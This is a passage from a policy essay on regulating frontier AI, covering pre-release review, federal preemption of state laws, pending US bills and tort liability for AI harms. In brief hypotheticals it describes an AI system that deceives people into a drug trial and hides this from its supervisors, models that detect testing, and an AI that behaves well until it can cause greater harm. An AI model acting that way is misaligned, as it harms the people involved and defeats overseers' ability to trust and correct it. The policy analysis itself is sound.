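The proposals also differ on who should examine the companies first. Anthropic would start with private evaluators and let the government supplement or replace them later. It would reduce conflicts of interest through pooled funding, public ratings of evaluators and random assignment. *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would start with government examiners and add private ones only when a market exists "that can resist capture". Government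 examiners seem the better starting point. As Khan notes, there are only about five frontier companies, so a government team could be faster and more independent than a new private industry dependent on those companies' fees.

### Whether politicians would abuse a veto

A government with the power to block dangerous models could also use it against a company it dislikes. The order against Fable 5 and the administration's long dispute with Anthropic make this a realistic concern. Government examiners inside companies would also see trade secrets and might informally pressure developers. The hazard-level proposal would limit the examiners to national security, excluding "content moderation or business decisions".

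Officials forced Fable 5 off the market without a new law, so refusing to pass one doesn't remove the danger of abuse. A law that required published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal would make abuse easier to detect and reverse. But it would constrain officials only if it also restricted their use of export controls to recall models, because otherwise they could use whichever power had fewer conditions.

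Congress could also limit the agency's discretion too much. Under Anthropic's framework, the agency could not act on its own assessment even if its staff found a danger that the private evaluator missed. A more balanced rule would let the agency block a release for, say, 30 days on its own evidence. To block it for longer, the agency would have to persuade a court. The developer would lose a month at most if the agency was wrong, and a biased official could not keep a product off the market for long.

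### Judging models without settled methods

Khan's most serious objection to OpenAI's blueprint is that many of the measurements it relies on don't exist. Experts haven't agreed on how to measure loss of control or self-improvement, and methods for measuring hacking, chemical, biological and nuclear risks are also unsettled. OpenAI doesn't define "severe risk", although several of its proposed duties depend on that term. Definitions can take years to settle. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still hadn't finished defining which incidents companies must report.

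This objection applies more to a veto than to a disclosure duty, since a bad measurement does less harm in a public report than when it blocks a useful product. But it doesn't justify waiting for perfect methods. Tests of exploit writing already separate strong models from weak ones, as ExploitBench did with Mythos Preview, so a regulator could start with hacking risks and extend its power to other risks as the methods improved. Bullock adds that a capable agency takes years to build, so Congress should start before it needs one.

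### State laws and the bills' prospects

OpenAI wants Congress to preempt (override) state laws that regulate frontier risks once a comprehensive federal system for the same risks is in place. Anthropic's June framework would allow preemption only if the federal law were at least as strong as the framework, and only for the functions that the federal law covers.

For three years, the draft Great American AI Act would override any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. It defines development to include deciding before deployment whether a model meets safety thresholds, so states could not set their own release standard. Bullock would accept a federal law that replaced only the three states' rules on catastrophic risk with equivalent federal ones, but he thinks courts would read the draft's wording more broadly. He concludes that the draft, as written, would do more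 harm than good.

Khan identifies a problem of timing. If Congress cancelled state laws immediately and CAISI needed two years to write its rules, nobody would enforce anything in between. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one had begun. A coalition letter to the Senate from ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and FAR.AI, asks for a federal minimum that states can exceed. The newest bills take this approach:

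| Bill | Sponsors | Effect on state laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte and Trahan | Overrides laws on AI development for three years | Discussion draft from June |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte and Trahan in July, Trahan for the revision | July version overrode three functions; revision spares stronger state laws | Introduced in July, since revised |
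| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Sets a minimum that states can exceed | Discussion draft published on 2 December |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Spares stronger state laws | Introduced |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Hawley and Blumenthal | Not a main feature | Introduced in 2025 |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three newest bills with sponsors from both parties, and Celeste Maloy is its only Republican sponsor. Obernolte had not formally signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control Congress, which may help the stricter bills, but President Trump could still veto them.

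## Liability for harm after release

Whether or not Congress passes any of these bills, people harmed by an AI model can sue its developer under tort law, which lets injured people recover money from whoever wrongfully injured them. The prospect of paying could lead a developer to hold back a dangerous model without being told to. Suppose a company expects to earn $500 million from a release and sees a 1% chance that the model will cause $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, so a company that had to pay for all the harm would do better not to release the model.

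The incentive is weaker if the company can't pay, or if a court accepts that the attacker would have succeeded with another model.

### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Under negligence, a company pays for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm from certain activities, however careful it was. Under product liability, manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries from defective products, sometimes without proof that they were careless.

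According to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), negligence is the only one of these liability theories that clearly applies to AI developers today. No state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. The first major lawsuits over general-purpose models mostly concern what chatbots said to their users, including some who killed themselves, rather than attacks on third parties.

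Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that negligence is too weak a standard because courts rarely ask whether an activity was worth its risks. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, not whether the trip was necessary. A court might similarly ask whether an AI developer ran the usual tests, but not whether it should have released the model at all. Weil wants courts or legislators to treat frontier AI as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, like blasting with dynamite. Developers would then be strictly liable for the foreseeable harm that makes the activity so dangerous.

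Ramakrishnan objects that stricter rules could suppress benefits that developers don't get paid for. If a model teaches a beginner to program so well that he later steals cryptocurrency, a general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft. Weil's version is narrower and might exclude this case, but the objection still applies to hacking tools. In the example of the hospital break-ins, the developer would pay for the two that the new model enabled and might receive nothing for the 15 that it helped prevent. Weil would reward such benefits with subsidies, which could work if governments could identify the right recipients.

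### When another model could have helped

A victim must also show that the company's conduct caused the harm. Courts normally use the but-for test, under which wrongful conduct is a cause if the injury would not have happened without it. The victim has to prove that the conduct was more likely than not a cause (Robertson, 2009).

In a hypothetical case, a criminal gets Model A to write an exploit and uses it to shut down a payment network, causing $100 billion of harm. Models B and C, from two other companies, could have written the same exploit. All three developers carelessly left out an inexpensive filter that would have blocked the request.

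If the criminal used only Model A, the court has to ask what he would have done had A refused. Suppose there is a 90% chance that he would have tried the other models, and a 50% chance that one of them would then have given him the exploit. There is then a 45% chance that the attack would have happened anyway, so A's missing filter was probably necessary for the attack and its developer is liable. If the other models were so easy to misuse that the 50% chance becomes 80%, the chance that the attack would have happened anyway rises to 72%, and A's developer is not liable.

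The but-for test therefore uses the same baseline as Anthropic's June comparison, in which every rival model is still available. Each of the three developers could blame the other two, and the victims might recover nothing even though all three were careless.

Courts make an exception when each of several causes was enough to produce the harm by itself. In the standard example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Sebok (2024) explains in *Symposium Remarks* that both people who wrongfully started the fires can be liable. The third *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, adopts this rule, and Sebok notes in *Damages* that each wrongdoer may owe all or part of the damages. The exception would probably apply if the criminal had used all three models together and each had written a complete exploit.

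It fits less well if the criminal used only Model A, because Models B and C gave him no help. The victims could reply that someone who shoots a man about to drink poisoned tea has still killed him. Model A's developer could answer that somebody had already poisoned the tea, whereas the criminal had not yet asked B or C for anything.

Courts may also be reluctant to extend the exception. The Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard calls it a seldom used theory that some people have urged the *Restatement*'s publisher to abandon. In 2021, the highest court in Massachusetts adopted the but-for test for most cases, including those with several alleged causes, and rejected a "substantial factor" test (Garmisa 2021). New York's legislature used similar wording in the RAISE Act four years later.

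| What the criminal did | Result of the but-for test | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Used A, and would probably have failed with B and C | A's carelessness was necessary | A's developer is liable |
| Used A, and would probably have succeeded with B or C | A's carelessness was not necessary | A's developer escapes, unless the court rejects the defence |
| Used all three, and each gave him a complete exploit | No single developer's carelessness was necessary | All three can be liable under the exception |
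| Used one, but nobody can tell which | One chance in three for each developer | The victims lose, unless the court shifts the burden of proof |

Legislators could settle the second case by barring a developer from citing a model that another company released carelessly. The developer could still cite a textbook or an ordinary security scanner, since nobody was at fault for making those available.

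The last row presents a problem of evidence. Companies that run models on their own computers may have logs of the criminal's requests, but if he runs an open-weight model on his own machine, its developer has no record. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who could not prove whose shot had hit him. California's highest court made each hunter prove that the shot wasn't his. Courts usually apply that rule only if the victim sues everyone who might be responsible, which may be impossible if one of the developers is abroad. A regulator could help by requiring companies to keep logs of high-risk requests as a condition of release.

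### When the whole industry is careless

The three developers might also argue that leaving out the filter was normal in their industry. The Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932) is the classic answer to this defence. Two tugs lost their barges in a storm that they could have avoided if they had received weather warnings on working radios. In a passage excerpted in Whitney's *Economics 319*, the court found that only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios, although an adequate set cost little. It still held the tugs' owner liable, because some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* lists later courts that have repeated the rule.

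Under this rule, Model A's developer can't prove that it took reasonable care by showing that B and C had no filter either. This is much stricter than company policies that let a developer relax its safeguards to match a careless rival. Once one company shows that a filter works, its competitors will find it harder to justify leaving it out.

*The T. J. Hooper* concerned an inexpensive device that already existed and did not stop the tugs from working. If a filter also blocks much legitimate programming, a court would have to weigh that loss. If no adequate safeguard exists, the only effective precaution may be to withhold the model, and Weil doubts that negligence law would often require that.

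### The criminal's own choice

Developers can also argue that the criminal was responsible for the harm. A criminal's act may be a superseding cause. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* quotes *Restatement* wording that defines this as an intervening force "sufficient to prevent liability" for someone whose wrongful conduct helped cause the harm. Courts are less likely to accept this argument when the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. For example, someone who negligently leaves a stranger's door unlocked may still be liable for a burglary.

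Frontier developers would find it especially hard to call misuse unforeseeable. Anthropic warned in its launch announcement, which Ramakrishnan quotes, that without safeguards Fable 5's abilities "could be misused to cause serious damage". Congress could change the law, as it did in 2005 when it shielded gun makers from liability for crimes committed with their products. Weil distinguishes the two industries because nobody knows how to make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers can build safeguards against misuse.

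A company's warning could become evidence against it in court. Ramakrishnan concludes that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, although society relies on them to discover those risks. This is a strong reason to use liability alongside prior review rather than instead of it, because a reviewer can require tests that a company's lawyers might prefer it not to run.

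### When the harm exceeds what the company can pay

Suppose the company from the start of this section is certain to lose in court but has only $10 billion. If the model causes $100 billion of harm, the company goes bankrupt and the victims lose the other $90 billion. With a 1% chance of disaster, the expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's expected payment is only $100 million. Releasing the model is now worth $400 million to the company on average, although the expected harm to other people is twice the company's profit.

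| | Company able to pay $100 billion | Company able to pay $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payment | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Expected profit after payment | −$500 million | +$400 million |
| Saving if a safeguard halves the chance of disaster | $500 million | $50 million |
| Saving if a safeguard cuts the harm to $20 billion | $800 million | Nothing |

If the safeguard that halves the chance of disaster costs $200 million, only the richer company has a financial reason to buy it. Worse, as the last row shows, the poorer company gains nothing by limiting the damage, because it goes bankrupt whether the harm is $20 billion or $100 billion. Its managers may care about the victims or their own reputations, but liability gives them no added reason to prevent harm beyond the first $10 billion.

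### Charging for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes making companies pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. If a model causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. In one hypothetical case, an AI system deceives people into joining a dangerous drug trial and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would therefore receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

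The $2 billion award matches the risk only if using such a system always leads to a successful lawsuit like this one. If it led to one only half the time, the award would have to be $4 billion to have the same effect on the company's decision. Courts would also have to change their practice, because they normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and are reluctant to award many times the actual loss. Weil thinks state courts or legislators could make these changes. He accepts that the risk would be difficult to estimate, but points out that a regulator would have to estimate it earlier and with less information.

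The method also works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. In the $100 billion example, punitive damages would have to make up the $90 billion that the company can't pay. If there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, damages of $90 million per near miss would be enough. If there were only ten, the damages would have to be $9 billion per near miss, which a company with $10 billion could pay only once.

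Companies might also learn to prevent the small harms that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger danger. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil acknowledges this problem and says awards should depend heavily on how closely the small harms are connected to the larger danger. The connection may be fairly close for hacking, since a filter that stops a model from helping attack one hospital may also stop it from helping attack a power grid. The connection is weaker for an AI system that behaves well until it has a chance to cause much greater harm.

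### Insurance before release

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for models that have more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither buy cover nor insure itself could not release the model. An insurer would then do much of what a licensing agency does, but with its own money at risk.

Full cover for the model in the example would cost at least $1 billion, because the insurer would face a 1% chance of paying $100 billion. The company expects to earn only $500 million, so it would hold back the model. A safeguard that halved the risk would cut the premium by $500 million, so a company with a more profitable model would pay $200 million for the safeguard.

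Insurers probably would not write a $100 billion policy. If together they covered only $30 billion, the insurance and the company's own $10 billion would pay for $40 billion of harm. Legislators would then have to keep the model off the market or leave victims exposed to the other $60 billion. Insurers also need the same evidence as regulators, and Weil acknowledges that methods for measuring the risks have to improve. The premium would also depend on the law of causation. If courts accepted the rival-model defence in half of all cases, insurers would expect to pay half as much, even though attacks would do just as much damage.

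The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear power companies to buy insurance but limits their liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue in Lawfare that existing negligence law already exposes AI developers to considerable liability, and they suggested the act as a possible model. Weil objects that a cap on liability makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims, because it weakens the incentive to prevent the largest disasters. Weil adds that governments know how to make reactors safe but don't know how to do the same for very capable AI.

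### Bills and principles that set the terms

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products under federal law. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product. They would be strictly liable for defects that make a system unreasonably dangerous, even when someone misuses it in a foreseeable way. Victims who allege a defective design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk, and could cite a competitor's better filter as evidence. The developer might cite a competitor's dangerous model to argue that its own had not caused the harm.

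The bill would also let victims recover from the deployer, meaning whoever used or operated the system, if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. This would help if a large bank had deployed a faulty model, but not if the only other deployer was the criminal. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue. Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* adds that the bill would cover harm that occurred before it became law, which raises questions of fairness.

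Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would have reduced developers' liability. A developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and followed the protocol before release, would have been liable for a "critical harm" only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says that this is not a common standard for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities and that intent would be very hard to prove.

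The bill defined a critical harm much as New York's RAISE Act did when the legislature passed it in June 2025. Under that definition, the shield would not have covered the attack on the payment network, because a human directed the attack and it involved no weapon of mass destruction. Victims could therefore have sued a careless developer over that attack, but not over a pandemic that its model had helped someone start.

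Under the bill's version of a "similarly safe" test, a developer didn't need to publish either document if it foresaw no material difference in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it had already evaluated. Unlike the European code, the bill did not require the earlier model to be safe. A developer with a suitable protocol could also meet the conditions by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models, whatever the tests found.

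OpenAI testified in support of Illinois's SB 3444, and Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the bill's liability shield and had only been silent about it, according to Miller (2026) in *It's just a bill*. The bill never left committee. Illinois instead adopted SB 315, which does not create a right for victims to sue, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

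In its June blueprint for federal law, OpenAI wrote that liability rules should "preserve accountability for severe harms" and provide no "blanket safe harbors". A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it has followed stated practices. Khan calls this "a stance rather than a standard", because OpenAI doesn't specify how careful developers must be, who may sue, or whether following the rules would protect developers. By ruling out only "blanket" safe harbours, OpenAI also leaves room for a conditional one, and a supporter of SB 3444 could have described that bill in those terms.

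| Proposal | What it would require | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weil's framework | Strict liability, punitive damages for near misses, and insurance that rises with capability | Academic proposal; Weil has worked with New York and Rhode Island legislators on liability bills |
| AI LEAD Act | Reasonable care in design and warnings, and strict liability for unreasonably dangerous defects | In the Senate Judiciary Committee since September 2025 |
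| OpenAI's principle | Liability for severe harms without a blanket safe harbour | A statement in OpenAI's blueprint, not a bill |
| SB 3444 | Published safety documents in return for protection, except for intentional or reckless harm | Sent back to the Illinois Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026 |

### Developers of open-weight models

Liability is least reliable for open-weight models. Developers can't see how people use these models, and they may have less money to pay damages because they may earn little from them. A judgment may also be worthless if a foreign developer has no assets in the victim's country. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the US to receive lawsuits, which would make them easier to sue but not necessarily easier to collect from.

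A developer might also blame whoever removed the safeguards. The AI LEAD Act would excuse the developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification", but only if the developer had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated the change. Every developer of open weights can anticipate that people will remove refusal training, so this defence should usually fail. Ramakrishnan adds that negligence covers open releases more reliably than product liability, which may not apply when nobody sells the model.

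Weil accepts that some harm from open releases is too indirect for any court to trace. If an open-weight release lets other developers catch up, and a company then rushes out a carelessly made product to stay ahead, people harmed by that product can't realistically sue the developer of the open model. He suggests that some direct regulation of open-weight models may be warranted. For models near the frontier, that should mean a review before release.

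### Whether passing a review should protect a company

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes three approaches to liability policy. The "stick" is an ordinary lawsuit, the "carrot" is immunity in return for audits and disclosure, and the "net" is a fund that compensates victims without deciding who was at fault. The carrot would appeal to regulators because companies would be more willing to submit to a voluntary review, and a developer that met every official condition would not have to fear that a jury would later decide it should have done more.

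Reviewers make mistakes, especially when they have only a few weeks and the model can detect the testing. Full immunity would leave victims to bear the losses from those mistakes. It would also reduce the company's incentive to fix dangers it discovered after release. Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could release a model because the government had run out of time to evaluate it, which would be no reason to protect the company from liability.

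The AI LEAD Act has a better rule. A product that breaks an applicable safety regulation automatically counts as defective for the risks the regulation addresses. A court may consider compliance in the developer's favour but can still find a defect. Passing a review could likewise count as evidence of care for the risks officials examined, provided the company told them everything it knew and acted on what it learned later.

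Protecting companies from punitive damages when they disclose risks would reduce their incentive to avoid looking for them. A company that reported a danger before release and met every condition regulators set could still owe victims compensation, but not punitive damages. Courts should give less weight to an approval that regulators granted because rival models were equally dangerous. Such an approval is evidence that blocking the model would have prevented little harm, but it does not show that the developer took reasonable care.
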